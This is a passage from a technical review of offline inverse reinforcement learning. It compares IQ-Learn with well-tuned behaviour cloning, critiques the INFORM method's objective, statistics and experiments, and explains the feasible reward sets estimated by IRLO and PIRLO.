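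Garg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task of three states and 100 steps. The expert's first action leads to a good state half the time and otherwise to a side state, where one action leads back to the good state. In the single demonstration, the expert by chance never entered the side state. Cloning therefore had no data on the side state and scored 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn scored 100. But this was the online version of IQ-Learn, which could visit the side state and observe where each action led. An offline learner with the same demonstration would have had no transitions from that state.

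IQ-Learn also tests whether using the dynamics helps in offline training, on CartPole, a task where a cart must keep a pole balanced. With one demonstration, performance rose and then decayed during training when γ = 0, which removes the next state from the penalty, but was stable when γ = 0.99. This is some evidence that the next-state term helps, though only on one small task.

### The original experiments

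The 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest. For the offline tests, Garg and colleagues trained an expert on each of three small tasks, CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft). They gave the learners 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 of the expert's trajectories, keeping only every twentieth step, or every fifth in LunarLander, as earlier work had done. Over ten repetitions, IQ-Learn outperformed cloning, Kostrikov and colleagues' ValueDICE and two other offline methods on all three tasks. With one trajectory, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

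The larger experiments were online, so IQ-Learn could practise in the environment. The following scores are for simulated robots that learn to hop, walk or run, with one or ten demonstrations:

| Robot | ValueDICE, 1 | IQ-Learn, 1 | Cloning, 10 | ValueDICE, 10 | IQ-Learn, 10 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,312 | 3,546 | 1,345 | 3,399 | 3,529 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,836 | 5,077 | 2,701 | 4,840 | 5,154 | 5,098 |
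| Walker | 3,843 | 5,134 | 3,730 | 4,384 | 5,212 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 1,806 | 4,363 | 2,272 | 4,507 | 4,683 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 645 | 5,227 | 2,057 | 2,001 | 5,288 | 5,313 |

On Atari games, with 20 demonstrations and images as input, IQ-Learn scored 19 on Pong against the expert's 21, 807 on Space Invaders against 823, and 3,025 on BeamRider against 4,295.

Garg and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 for CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for Pong. For Hopper, they correlated total rewards over whole episodes, which is a weak test of the reward for individual steps because potential shaping largely cancels in those totals.

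### Do offline methods beat well-tuned cloning?

If the core of offline IQ-Learn is cloning, any advantage over cloning must come from the penalty or other details of training. Researchers had already argued about this for ValueDICE, which uses the same telescoping identity to match the expert's occupancy but measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that, with one demonstration and no interaction, ValueDICE outperformed cloning on simulated robots even when both used the same regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting).

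Li and colleagues reproduced the result and then removed most of the gap. Cloning did well early in training and got worse later, a sign of overfitting. When they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert from a single demonstration. ValueDICE performed poorly without its regularisation. Their version of cloning also predicted a single action instead of a probability distribution, because learning the distribution in the same network had hurt performance.

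Li and colleagues attribute the similarity to the fact that an offline method can only adjust its policy on states in the log. In the simplest case, with γ = 0 and a separate entry for each state and action, they prove that the cloned policy is one of the best solutions to ValueDICE's objective. For γ above 0, they prove a similar result only for a related method with a simpler distance. ValueDICE with γ = 0 could still outperform unregularised cloning in their tests, so looking ahead cannot have been the whole reason for its success. Kang reads their work as showing that regularisation and network design can account for the entire improvement. Li and colleagues are more cautious and say that their results don't imply ValueDICE is weaker than cloning.

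Li and colleagues cite a proof that for every offline method there is some environment in which it falls short of the expert by at least the order of S/((1 − γ)²m), where S is the number of states and m is the number of logged steps. Cloning achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no other offline method can have a substantially better worst case, though one can still beat cloning on particular tasks.

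The simulated robots are far from the worst case for cloning, because their movements are almost deterministic and they always start in nearly the same position. A cloned policy that accurately copies one complete run therefore never meets an unfamiliar state. If steps are deleted from the demonstrations, the policy has to pass through states missing from them. With ten demonstrations reduced to every twentieth step, ValueDICE failed even when it could interact with the environment, while an adversarial method called DAC still worked.

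These findings weaken parts of the case for IQ-Learn. In their offline tests, Garg and colleagues deleted most of the steps from the demonstrations, which puts cloning at a disadvantage. A robot's stored trajectories would normally be complete. Their cloning scores with ten demonstrations also look low. On Hopper, cloning scored 1,345 against the expert's 3,533, although Kostrikov and colleagues had found that cloning could match the expert with ten demonstrations. The two groups used different demonstrations, but a poorly tuned baseline probably explains part of the difference. The same caution applies to SoftDICE, a revision of ValueDICE that removes a bias in its training. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) report in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that it recovered the expert's policy offline from one demonstration, but regularised cloning can nearly do this too.

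Later evidence suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) shows that IQ-Learn, without the randomness bonus and the penalty, has the same objective as the paper's own method, SPOIL. IQ-Learn solves for the best policy at every Q, which can make the objective change abruptly and explains why it needs so much regularisation. SPOIL instead changes the policy in small steps and finds the worst-case Q at each step. It is therefore guaranteed to approach the expert's performance however complicated the expert's policy is, as long as the Q-functions are simple enough to learn. Standard guarantees for cloning instead assume that the expert's policy belongs to a manageable class.

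Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL on the same three small tasks, using Garg and colleagues' expert data and deleting steps in the same way. SPOIL did about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning. In an artificial environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven underlying features, cloning with a neural network policy did much worse than SPOIL. They designed that environment to have simple values and a complex policy, and they say cloning should do better in the reverse case, which is not unusual.

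*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests offline IQ-Learn at a larger scale, on language models, and rewrites it as likelihood training plus a penalty that links the values of successive steps. With the smallest datasets, likelihood training alone overfitted badly. Adding the penalty reduced the overfitting, but adding only a bonus for randomness did not. This supports the view that offline IQ-Learn is cloning with a useful regulariser, and that the regulariser matters most when demonstrations are scarce.

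Overfitting is not always harmful, however. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained cloned policies for simulated robot arms on 10,000 to 30,000 episodes. The policies kept improving or held steady long after their error on unseen data had begun to rise, and stopping training when that error was lowest would have produced much worse policies. This may be because an overfitted policy follows the nearest demonstration closely and so avoids drifting into unfamiliar states. Li and colleagues' diagnosis may therefore apply only when data are very scarce.

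Park and Levine note that cloning remains the basis of most large-scale robot control. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) reverses IQ-Learn's order by starting from an existing cloned policy and estimating Q-values from it to guide further practice on the robot. Offline IQ-Learn has the advantage of also producing a reward, but the case for using it over well-tuned cloning is modest for someone who only wants to reproduce the logged behaviour.

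### The data IQ-Learn assumes

IQ-Learn needs expert trajectories that include the next state after each action, and it assumes that a single soft-optimal policy produced them. A learner's log does not meet that assumption. One remedy is to use only the learner's late, successful runs as expert data. Because of the telescoping identity, the early runs can still be used to estimate the second term of the objective, and IQ-Learn can learn where bad actions lead by including their transitions in the penalty.

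Without such extra transitions or live interaction, IQ-Learn has no information about the dynamics away from the expert's route, so its Q-values there are only the neural network's extrapolations. The reward formula also needs a next state, so the analyst can compute rewards only for logged transitions or with a model that predicts the next state. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse after the environment changes.

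An agent taught with TAMER poses another problem because it is greedy. If it always takes the same action in a state, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between that action's Q-value and the others widens, however large the gap already is. Only the penalty limits the gap, so the size of the recovered preference depends on the analyst's choice of α and is weak evidence of how strongly the teacher preferred the action.

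## INFORM: feedback first, inverse learning afterwards

A TAMER agent learns quickly from a teacher's ratings but often fails when its surroundings change. VI-TAMER handles such changes better because it plans ahead, but it needs a complete model of the environment. In *Learning while Sleeping*, Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2024) tried to obtain a far-sighted policy without such a model or more feedback from the teacher.

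INFORM (INverse Forward Offline Reinforcement Model) has two phases. A teacher first trains a myopic agent, which stores everything it does. The agent then stops acting, and a modified version of IQ-Learn infers a far-sighted policy and a reward function from the stored trajectories. The order of the phases is inspired by sleep, when the brain replays recent memories and turns them into more general knowledge. The mathematics doesn't depend on this analogy.

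### How the agent fills its memory

The feedback phase is TAMER with γ = 0. At every step, the agent also stores the state, the action, the next state and the teacher's rating. When the episode ends, an automatic check tags the whole trajectory as a success or a failure, and the agent adds it to a permanent replay buffer.

Tarakli and Di Nuovo tested INFORM on two simulated tasks. One was Knox and Stone's gridworld maze, with 30 cells (36 according to Tarakli's thesis, which describes INFORM at greater length). A run succeeds if the agent reaches the goal in under 30 steps. The other was Pusher, in which a jointed robot arm pushes a cylinder towards a target. A run succeeds if the cylinder ends up within 0.08 units of the target. Pusher's actions are continuous, so the agent cannot compare the predicted ratings of all of them. A separate network therefore learns to choose actions with high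 predicted ratings, and its training includes a bonus for randomness.

The maze's threshold for success is loose. The shortest path in Knox and Stone's layout takes 19 moves, but a run with ten wasted moves still passes. A successful trajectory can therefore contain many actions the teacher did not approve of, and they all receive the same tag.

### Successes in place of an expert

IQ-Learn needs demonstrations from an expert and, for harder tasks, live interaction with the environment. INFORM has neither in its offline phase, so it makes two substitutions. The successful trajectories take the place of the expert's data, and the whole buffer, failures included, takes the place of live interaction. The discount factor rises from 0 to 0.99. Once INFORM has fitted a Q-function, it computes the reward for each transition with IQ-Learn's formula:

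r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

The buffer contains both success tags and ratings, but the offline phase trains only on states, actions, next states and tags. The teacher's judgement therefore affects the inferred reward function only through the behaviour it produced. If an agent with a programmed reward had produced the same trajectories, INFORM would infer the same reward function from them.

This can lose part of what the teacher wanted. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot scolds it for crossing a rug on its way to the dock. Early runs cross the rug and later ones go around it, but all reach the dock, so the check tags them all as successes. INFORM would then imitate a mixture of the two routes. The buffer contains the ratings that distinguish the routes, but the method doesn't use them.

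The tags also contain information that the teacher did not supply, so INFORM doesn't recover the goal from approval alone. Whoever programmed the check had already specified the goal. In the maze, the check is almost the same as the environment's reward function, although Tarakli and Di Nuovo say that it relies on observations and not on a traditional reward function. The environment gives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, and the tag records whether the agent reached it in time.

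Filtering by success keeps most of the agent's clumsiest behaviour out of the data INFORM treats as expert, because that behaviour usually ends in failure. But the successful trajectories still come from many versions of a changing policy. Inefficient successes also count for more if the offline phase samples individual steps uniformly, since a 29-step success supplies about 50% more steps than a 19-step one.

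Selecting trajectories by their outcome creates a further bias when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose an action leads to the goal half the time and into a pit otherwise. The successful trajectories include only the times it led to the goal, so the action looks safe in the data used in place of expert demonstrations.

### The objective as printed

Both the paper and the thesis state that the offline phase looks for the Q-function that maximises

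J(Q) = −Eₛ[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − E_b[V(s) − γV(s′)]

where Eₛ is an average over the successful trajectories and E_b is an average over the whole buffer.

The minus sign at the start of J is the opposite of IQ-Learn's and leaves J with no maximum. Lowering every Q-value by 1 also lowers every V by 1, which raises each half of J by 1 − γ. Repeating this raises J without limit. Maximizing J would also lower the Q-values of the actions that led to success.

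The sign is probably a misprint, because agents trained on the objective as printed could hardly have matched an expert. Garg and colleagues present their algorithm as gradient descent on −J, where the expert's term has a minus sign and the other term has a plus. Mixing the two conventions would produce the printed formula. Tarakli has published the code on GitHub, and anyone who reuses the method should check the sign there.

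With the sign corrected, the objective is

J(Q) = Eₛ[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − E_b[V(s) − γV(s′)]

INFORM still lacks IQ-Learn's penalty on squared rewards, without which IQ-Learn is behaviour cloning. INFORM would likewise be behaviour cloning of the successes if the successes and the whole buffer have the same mix of starting states. V(s) − γV(s′) then has the same average over both datasets, by the telescoping identity, so it cancels and leaves only the log-likelihood of the successful actions. The failures would have no effect, and the discount factor would affect only how much weight early steps receive.

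Any real far-sightedness must therefore come from something missing from the printed objective, most likely the penalty. Tarakli and Di Nuovo based their settings on those of Garg and colleagues, so their code may well include the penalty.

### Uniform draws from short runs

The cancellation also requires complete trajectories with discounted weights, but INFORM's pseudocode draws batches from the buffer, which most implementations do uniformly.

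Suppose a run has two steps, V is 1, 2 and 3 at its three states, and γ = 0.9. The steps contribute

1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8

2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7

The uniform average is −0.75, but it should equal the start-state term, (1 − 0.9) × 1 = 0.1. The right weights give 0.1 × (−0.8 + 0.9 × −0.7) = −0.143, which is still 0.243 too low. The missing 0.243 belongs to the steps that would have followed if the run had continued. At γ = 0.99, the missing part is large for a 30-step run, because 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of the total weight falls after step 30.

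When the two averages don't cancel, their difference can grow without limit. Potential shaping can raise some values of V and lower others without changing the policy, and J rises in proportion. Without a penalty, the size of the recovered rewards would depend on when training stops.

Some of these changes go in the wrong direction. In the example, lowering the final V from 3 to 2 raises the uniform average from −0.75 to −0.3. Successful endings make up a larger share of the success data than of the whole buffer, so lowering the value at the goal improves the objective. An implementation can prevent this by treating the goal as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and giving it a suitable fixed value. *LS-IQ*, which handles absorbing states explicitly, outperformed earlier methods most clearly in environments with such states.

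Garg and colleagues also sampled from a buffer, but they did so online and kept adding runs of the current policy. For offline training, they used only the expert's data. INFORM therefore applies the online formula to a buffer that never changes, which the original experiments did not test.

### A simulated teacher

No person taught the agents in these experiments. Tarakli and Di Nuovo wanted to test the offline phase without the variability of human feedback, so they used an "oracle", a fully trained agent that rates each action with its own Q-function:

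h(s,a) = 1 if Q(s,a) ≥ αQ(s,a*), and 0 otherwise

Here a* is the oracle's preferred action, and α rises during training, so praise becomes rarer. Feedback is limited to praise or silence to imitate people's bias towards positive feedback.

For the cleaning robot on the floor, the values with γ = 0.9 are 9 for moving and 8.1 for staying. At α = 0.8, the threshold is 7.2, so the oracle praises both actions. At α = 0.95, the threshold is 8.55, so the oracle praises only moving.

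The rule is very lenient when the oracle's discount factor is close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward only at the goal, a step backwards in the maze adds two steps to the route and reduces the value by just 2%, so the oracle would rate that step as good until α exceeded 0.98. How much the agent learns from the ratings therefore depends heavily on the schedule for α.

The rule allows no praise at all if the values are negative and α is below 1. For example, if the best action has a value of −10 and α = 0.8, the threshold is −8, so even the best action falls short. Pusher's standard reward consists of penalties, and the scores in Tarakli and Di Nuovo's charts are negative throughout. An oracle trained on that reward would give almost no feedback until α reached 1. A value of α above 1 would allow some praise, but raising it further would make the oracle praise more actions over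 time, not fewer. The agents did learn Pusher, so the code presumably uses a different rule or shifts the values first.

A person would also be harder to learn from than the oracle. The oracle reacts immediately, never makes a careless mistake, and has already learned the task from the environment's reward. Human trainers often praise agents that are doing badly, as Knox and Stone found, but once α is close to 1, the oracle praises only nearly optimal actions. An agent that follows this praise ends up close to the oracle's policy, so the later trajectories in the buffer are nearly expert demonstrations, the kind of data IQ-Learn was designed for.

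The absence of disapproval makes exploration harder, because ordinary TAMER relies on disapproval to explore. If an unpraised action's predicted rating starts at 0 and its actual rating is 0, the prediction doesn't change, so the agent has to find a better action through random tie-breaking or noise in its network.

### Performance on the original tasks

The simulated teacher trained agents for 100 episodes with five random seeds in the maze, and for 500 episodes with three seeds in Pusher. INFORM then learned from each buffer without further interaction. For comparison, Tarakli and Di Nuovo trained an expert on the environment's reward.

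In the maze, INFORM's policies reached the goal about as quickly as the expert and varied less between seeds than TAMER's. In Pusher, INFORM performed about as well as TAMER. The offline phase therefore preserved what the agent had learned. This is useful because offline training can easily ruin a good policy. But these tests can't show that the new policy looks further ahead, because a myopic policy with good ratings in every state already solves both tasks.

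Tarakli also reports that INFORM converged faster than TAMER. This comparison is hard to interpret because the charts show both learning curves against the number of environment steps, but the offline phase takes no such steps and starts only after TAMER has finished collecting the data. If the interaction needed for both phases is counted, INFORM cannot be faster than the TAMER run it depends on.

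Tarakli and Di Nuovo describe INFORM as the first successful method for learning a non-myopic policy from human feedback without a model of the environment, in both discrete and continuous tasks. The method does run without a model, but the feedback was simulated, and the only evidence for non-myopic behaviour comes from the tests in altered environments.

### An obstacle in Pusher

To test robustness, they blocked the straight route between the cylinder's starting position and the target with three blocks, each 3 cm wide. They then ran the TAMER and INFORM policies without retraining, for 100 episodes in each of three runs, always from the same initial state.

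INFORM's policies left the cylinder significantly closer to the target (p < 0.0001) and were more likely to move it around the blocks. This is the best evidence that the offline phase helps, because neither policy was trained with the obstacle.

The p-value overstates how strong the evidence is. Tarakli and Di Nuovo trained each method only three times and report large differences between seeds. A permutation test comparing three runs with three others cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, even if every INFORM run beats every TAMER run. The reported value therefore probably comes from treating all the episodes as independent. But 100 episodes of one policy from the same initial state mostly repeat the same measurement. The episodes show that these particular INFORM policies did better, but give much less information about how another training run would turn out.

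The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Tarakli and Di Nuovo attribute it to the high discount factor, which they think captures the environment's dynamics more accurately. But the logged trajectories contain no blocks, so INFORM could not have learned from them how the cylinder behaves around blocks. Its policy might have learned to recover from a wider range of positions because the buffer included the failures.

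Another possible explanation is the bonus for randomness. Tarakli and Di Nuovo took the obstacle test from Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, where "maximum entropy" refers to this bonus. In TAMER's policy network, the bonus covers only the current step, while INFORM's Q-function also includes the randomness available later. INFORM could therefore have learned more varied ways of pushing the cylinder without learning more about the teacher's goal.

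### A wall in the maze

Tarakli and Di Nuovo tested the recovered reward last. They trained INFORM in the original maze, then blocked the best path with a wall. They trained new agents in the altered maze for 300 episodes, using tabular Q-learning (which stores a separate value for each state and action) and the recovered reward, with no further feedback. These agents found the new best path faster than agents that learned from the environment's reward of +1 at the goal.

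TAMER's policies always failed in the altered maze. According to Tarakli's thesis, their runs ended after 29.2 steps on average, with a reward of 0. But these policies were not retrained, while the new agents had 300 episodes to explore the altered maze. The comparison shows only that a frozen policy can fail where a newly trained one succeeds, and this would happen with many rewards. A fairer comparison would also train new agents on TAMER's predicted ratings with a high discount factor, as Knox and Stone did in their blocked-path test of VI-TAMER.

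The recovered reward's success is surprising, because the formula for it rewards pushing against the wall. In the original maze, the best move from s leads to a better state, and the formula subtracts the discounted value of that state. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays in s and the formula subtracts only γV(s). In the ideal case, in which V(s) is simply the highest Q-value in s, each failed attempt pays

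Q(s,a) − γV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s)

Pushing forever is therefore worth V(s), exactly as much as taking the old path used to be.

Suppose γ = 0.9, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the old path from s takes three steps and the detour takes five. Then V(s) = 0.9² = 0.81. Each push against the wall gives a reward of 0.081, so pushing forever has a discounted return of 0.81. The detour gives no reward until its last step, so its return is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. An agent that optimises the recovered reward would therefore push against the wall forever. This holds for any detour longer than the old path and any γ between 0 and 1.

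The problem is more general than this example. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the recovered reward for any fitted Q is

r(s,a,s′) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

The last two terms are potential shaping, so they do not affect which policy is best. This remains true after someone changes the maze, because the terms use the state that the agent reaches. The rest of the reward is log π(a|s), which only describes the old behaviour. For a soft-optimal learner, the old policy would therefore remain the best one in any maze.

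The successful agents must have benefited from some detail of the implementation or of the fitted Q-function, possibly the way episodes end. Ordinary Q-learning has no bonus for randomness, and log π(a|s) is never above 0. Apart from the shaping, every step therefore carries a penalty, and an agent can avoid further penalties by reaching the goal and ending the episode.

Whether a detour is worthwhile then depends on how confident the fitted policy is. Suppose γ = 0.99, there are four actions, and the goal has a value of 0. In s, the fitted policy chooses the blocked move with probability p and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three. After the first step of a five-step detour, it gives each action a probability of 0.25. Leaving out the shaping, which adds the same amount to both options, the totals are:

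| Probability of the blocked move, p | Pushing forever | Taking the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −10.5 | −8.8 |
| 0.99 | −1.0 | −11.1 |

The reward learned from the less confident policy leads the agent around the wall, while the one from the more confident policy keeps it pushing. A better imitation of the old behaviour can therefore transfer worse. The successful agent also relies on the environment to end the episode at the goal, so the reward need not reflect what the teacher wanted. A constant reward of −1 per step would also lead the agent to take the shortest detour.

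Another possible explanation is that the code stored one reward for each state and action, calculated with the next states of the original maze. In the ideal case, pushing against the wall would then earn no reward, and the detour would have the higher return. The length of training may also matter. At γ = 0.99, each push in the ideal case gives a reward of at most 0.01, so an agent might settle on the detour before learning that pushing is worth slightly more.

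A simpler explanation for the faster learning is that the recovered reward is dense. Tarakli and Di Nuovo found that it is denser than the environment's reward, which is 0 until the agent happens to reach the goal. A reward that favours moves along the old path can guide exploration through the parts of the maze that haven't changed. This helps in practice, but it doesn't show that the reward captures the purpose of the task.

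### The missing comparisons

After the feedback phase, INFORM filters the trajectories, retrains the policy with a different algorithm, raises the discount factor and infers a reward. Tarakli and Di Nuovo compare the final result only with TAMER and the expert, so their experiments cannot show which of these changes matters.

The most important missing comparison is with behaviour cloning on the successful trajectories, because the corrected objective reduces to behaviour cloning without its penalty. A cloned policy might match INFORM on the original tasks and perhaps even around the obstacle. If it did, inverse learning would add only a reward function, and the usefulness of that function would depend on the wall test.

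Offline reinforcement learning could use the tags directly. The analyst would assign a reward of 1 to the last step of each successful run and 0 to every other step, then learn a Q-function with γ = 0.99 from the whole buffer. This needs no more information than INFORM uses, and the failures would clearly contribute, since they show which actions lead away from success. It would also avoid inferring a goal that the success check already defines.

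Running the inverse phase with γ = 0 would test the claim about far-sightedness. The data, the network and the bonus for randomness would stay the same, so a drop in performance around the obstacle would suggest that the original performance there depended on looking ahead. Garg and colleagues made this comparison for IQ-Learn on a small balancing task, but INFORM's experiments change the discount factor and the algorithm together.

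A live human teacher would change what the buffer contains. Tarakli and Di Nuovo recommend testing the method with one, and studying how irrational feedback affects it. If a person rewards bad actions, reacts late or stops rating early, the agent may produce fewer successes, or none. If the buffer contains no successes, INFORM has nothing to imitate, however good the teacher's individual ratings were.

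### How much data the offline phase needs

Tarakli and Di Nuovo leave open how much data the consolidation needs and how good the data must be. In her thesis, Tarakli suggests that the differences between seeds may reflect how diverse and representative the stored trajectories are, and calls for research on how to select, weight or augment them.

A log can cover far more of the maze than of Pusher. A maze with 30 cells and four actions has 120 state-action pairs, and a hundred episodes of at least 19 steps contain at least 1,900 transitions, so the early wandering could cover much of the maze. Pusher has a continuous range of arm positions, cylinder positions and actions, so no log can contain them all. The fitted Q-function has to extrapolate from similar situations away from the usual route. The differences between seeds in the obstacle test are consistent with this, though three runs are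 too few to establish the cause.

Two easy experiments on the existing buffers would be useful. Training INFORM on only the last 20, 50 or 100 episodes would show how many early runs it needs. Removing the failures and keeping everything else the same would show whether they help. The paper describes INFORM as learning from both successful and unsuccessful trajectories, but it doesn't report a version without the failures.

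Tarakli started from IQ-Learn's settings and tuned them so that training was stable across different buffer sizes and trajectory lengths. If the tuning involved running candidate policies in the environment, the method used information that an analyst with only a stored log would not have.

There seems to be no published replication of INFORM. Tarakli's thesis proposes alternating between live teaching and offline consolidation, which would let a teacher correct mistakes introduced by the offline phase. It also suggests extending INFORM to tasks without a clear definition of success, where the robot would have to infer what a child wants. This would require replacing the success tags, perhaps with the ratings INFORM already stores.

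*When Robots Sleep* (2026) applies the sleep analogy to a different problem, in which a robot forgets old skills as it learns new ones. While awake, the robot learns a skill and saves a compact memory of it. During "sleep", it trains on the memories of all its skills, using a bargaining rule from game theory to balance their conflicting objectives in the shared policy. If performance on an earlier skill has dropped too far, an extra term can keep the policy close to its previous version. This method retains skills whose objectives are already known, whereas INFORM tries to infer an objective from behaviour.

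## Feasible reward sets: what a fixed log can determine

IQ-Learn and INFORM each return one reward function, although many others explain the same trajectories equally well. An alternative is to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the expert's behaviour, and choose from it later. Lazzati and colleagues worked out how much of this set a fixed log can determine.

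They use the expert's log to learn which actions the expert takes, and a second log, from a behaviour policy that may be less skilled, to learn where actions lead. INFORM divides its data similarly, using the successful trajectories as the expert's log and the whole buffer as the second log.

The model here differs slightly from the one in the earlier sections. Every run lasts H steps, there is no discounting, and both the reward and the policy may depend on the step. The expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. A reward is compatible with the expert if no other policy has a higher expected total reward than the expert's. The method doesn't use how often an agent chooses each action, so it doesn't require the soft-optimal model.

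### Optimal everywhere, or only from the start

Metelli and colleagues, who introduced the feasible set in 2021, required the expert's action to be the best in every state at every step. This is a problem when the log is incomplete. Suppose the cleaning robot's home has a balcony that the expert never enters. A reward belongs to their set only if it makes the expert's action on the balcony the best one there, but that action is unknown.

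Lazzati and colleagues show that if the log misses at least one state at every step, only very simple rewards are certain to belong to the older set. From the second step onwards, each of these rewards assigns the same number to the expert's action in every state and no larger number to any other action, so none of them can represent the dock as better than the floor.

The replacement requires only that the expert's policy earn the highest expected total reward from the starting states. This is the same as requiring the expert's action to be the best one in every state the expert reaches. The expert's choice on the balcony no longer matters, because a policy that copies the expert everywhere else never goes there.

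But even this set depends on facts that the log may not contain. To decide whether docking is better than opening the balcony door, the analyst has to know what happens after the door opens. Two homes could differ only in where that door leads. If the robot never opened it, both homes produce the same logs, so any algorithm gives the same answers in both. But the feasible sets differ, and no estimate can be close to both. The algorithm therefore fails at least half the time in one of the homes, however long the log is. A gap in the log is harmless only if it can't affect the comparison, such as when it concerns states that no policy can reach.

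### The cautious set and the permissive set

Although the feasible set itself is out of reach, Lazzati and colleagues found two sets that enclose it and that a log can determine. Let R(p) be the feasible set in an environment p. Now consider every environment p′ that agrees with the true one on all the logged actions and does anything at all elsewhere. Then

sub-feasible set = the intersection of R(p′) over all these environments

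super-feasible set = the union of R(p′) over all these environments

The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are compatible with the expert under every environment consistent with the log, and the super-feasible set contains those compatible under at least one. The true environment is among these, so the true feasible set lies between the two. Lazzati and colleagues prove that a given log cannot support tighter bounds.

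Suppose the expert's action in some state is worth 1, counting all later rewards. Another action, which the log doesn't contain, gives a reward of x now and leads to an unknown state worth between 0 and 1. The expert's choice is optimal if the other action is worth no more than 1. In the worst case, the unknown state is worth 1, so the cautious set requires x + 1 ≤ 1, or x ≤ 0. In the best case, it is worth 0, so the permissive set requires only x ≤ 1. If x = 0.3, we can't tell from the log whether the reward makes the expert's choice optimal.

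The same reasoning can check a whole reward function proposed by the analyst. An algorithm works backwards from the last step, computing the highest and lowest value each action could have if the unlogged actions lead to the best or worst possible states. The number of operations grows as HS²A, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions, so the check is quick for small problems.

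### When only the expert left a log

If the only log is the expert's, it records no alternatives to the expert's actions, and any alternative might lead to the best possible state. For the expert's action to be optimal even then, its immediate reward must be at least as high as the alternative's. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward function in the cautious set meets this condition.

This excludes any goal that involves giving something up now for a later benefit. Suppose the robot leaves a patch of dirt uncleaned because its battery is nearly empty and it needs to reach the dock. Its owner values cleaning the patch at 0.3, but if the robot stopped to clean, it would run out of power and achieve nothing more. The true reward has x = 0.3 and is outside the cautious set because nothing in the expert's log shows that stopping is a mistake.

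If the second log contains even one run in which the robot stopped to clean and ran out of battery, we learn that the unknown state is worth 0, and the condition becomes x ≤ 1. The cautious set then includes the owner's reward. More generally, once the log shows that an alternative leads to a different state than the expert's action does, the set includes some rewards that are higher for the alternative at that step.

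Lazzati and colleagues call the result a bitter lesson, because it implies that IRL from expert data is close to behaviour cloning. Offline IQ-Learn is also close to behaviour cloning, but for a different reason: its objective without the penalty is cloning. The result concerns only what an analyst can be certain of, and the permissive set still contains the owner's reward along with many wrong ones.

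### IRLO and the rarest logged action

IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) estimates both sets from finite logs. It relies on an expert-covering assumption, which requires the behaviour policy to have a nonzero probability of taking the expert's action in every state and step the expert reaches. This is always true if the expert produced both logs. Lazzati and colleagues make the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and say that pooling the two logs would make it unnecessary.

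IRLO has three steps:

1. From the expert's log, it lists the states that the expert reaches at each step and the action taken in each.
2. From the second log, it lists every combination of state, action and step that occurs, and estimates the probability of each next state by counting.
3. It computes the cautious and permissive sets as if these estimates were exact, leaving the consequences of all other actions open.

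Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of runs that suffices in the second log is

H⁴ ln(1/δ) (ln(1/δ) + S) / (ρε²) + ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ))

Here ε is the error allowed in the rewards, δ is the probability of failure, and S is now the largest number of states that the behaviour policy reaches at any one step. The most important quantity is ρ, the probability that a run contains the rarest combination of state, action and step that the behaviour policy produces.

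The second term is the number of runs needed to see that combination at least once. If it occurs in one run in 1,000, the analyst needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The first term is larger because estimating where an action leads takes many observations of it. If the analyst cares about the average error over the log instead of the worst error, the number of different combinations replaces 1/ρ in the first term, but the second term stays the same. The expert's log can be much shorter, since it only has to contain each of the expert's actions once.

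Under this bound, adding a rare blunder to the behaviour policy increases the amount of data required, even though the log then contains more information. IRLO is designed to find the tightest possible sets, and the blunder makes tighter sets possible. An analyst can instead ignore every combination rarer than some threshold and treat its consequences as unknown. This makes the sets wider, but the threshold replaces ρ in the bound. The threshold must be low enough to keep the expert's actions.

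### PIRLO: a guarantee for finite data

IRLO treats its estimates as exact, so it can accept a reward that doesn't fit or reject one that does. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, allows for errors by putting a margin around each estimated distribution of next states. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. A reward enters the cautious set if it is compatible under every environment within the margins, and the permissive set if it is compatible under at least one.

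With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated cautious set lies inside the true feasible set, and the estimated permissive set contains it. An algorithm could meet this guarantee trivially by returning the empty set and the set of all rewards, so Lazzati and colleagues also prove that both of PIRLO's sets approach the sets they estimate as the log grows.

Suppose the alternative action leads to a state worth 1 with a true probability of 0.4, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The second log contains this action 100 times, and 35 of those led to the better state. In a tiny problem with two states per step and ten logged combinations, PIRLO's formula gives a margin of about 0.25 at 95% confidence, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60. If the expert's total is still known to be 1, the conditions on x are:

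| Information about the action | Cautious set | Permissive set |
|---|---|---|
| Never logged | x ≤ 0 | x ≤ 1 |
| 100 observations, IRLO | x ≤ 0.65 | x ≤ 0.65 |
| 100 observations, PIRLO | x ≤ 0.40 | x ≤ 0.90 |
| True probability known | x ≤ 0.60 | x ≤ 0.60 |

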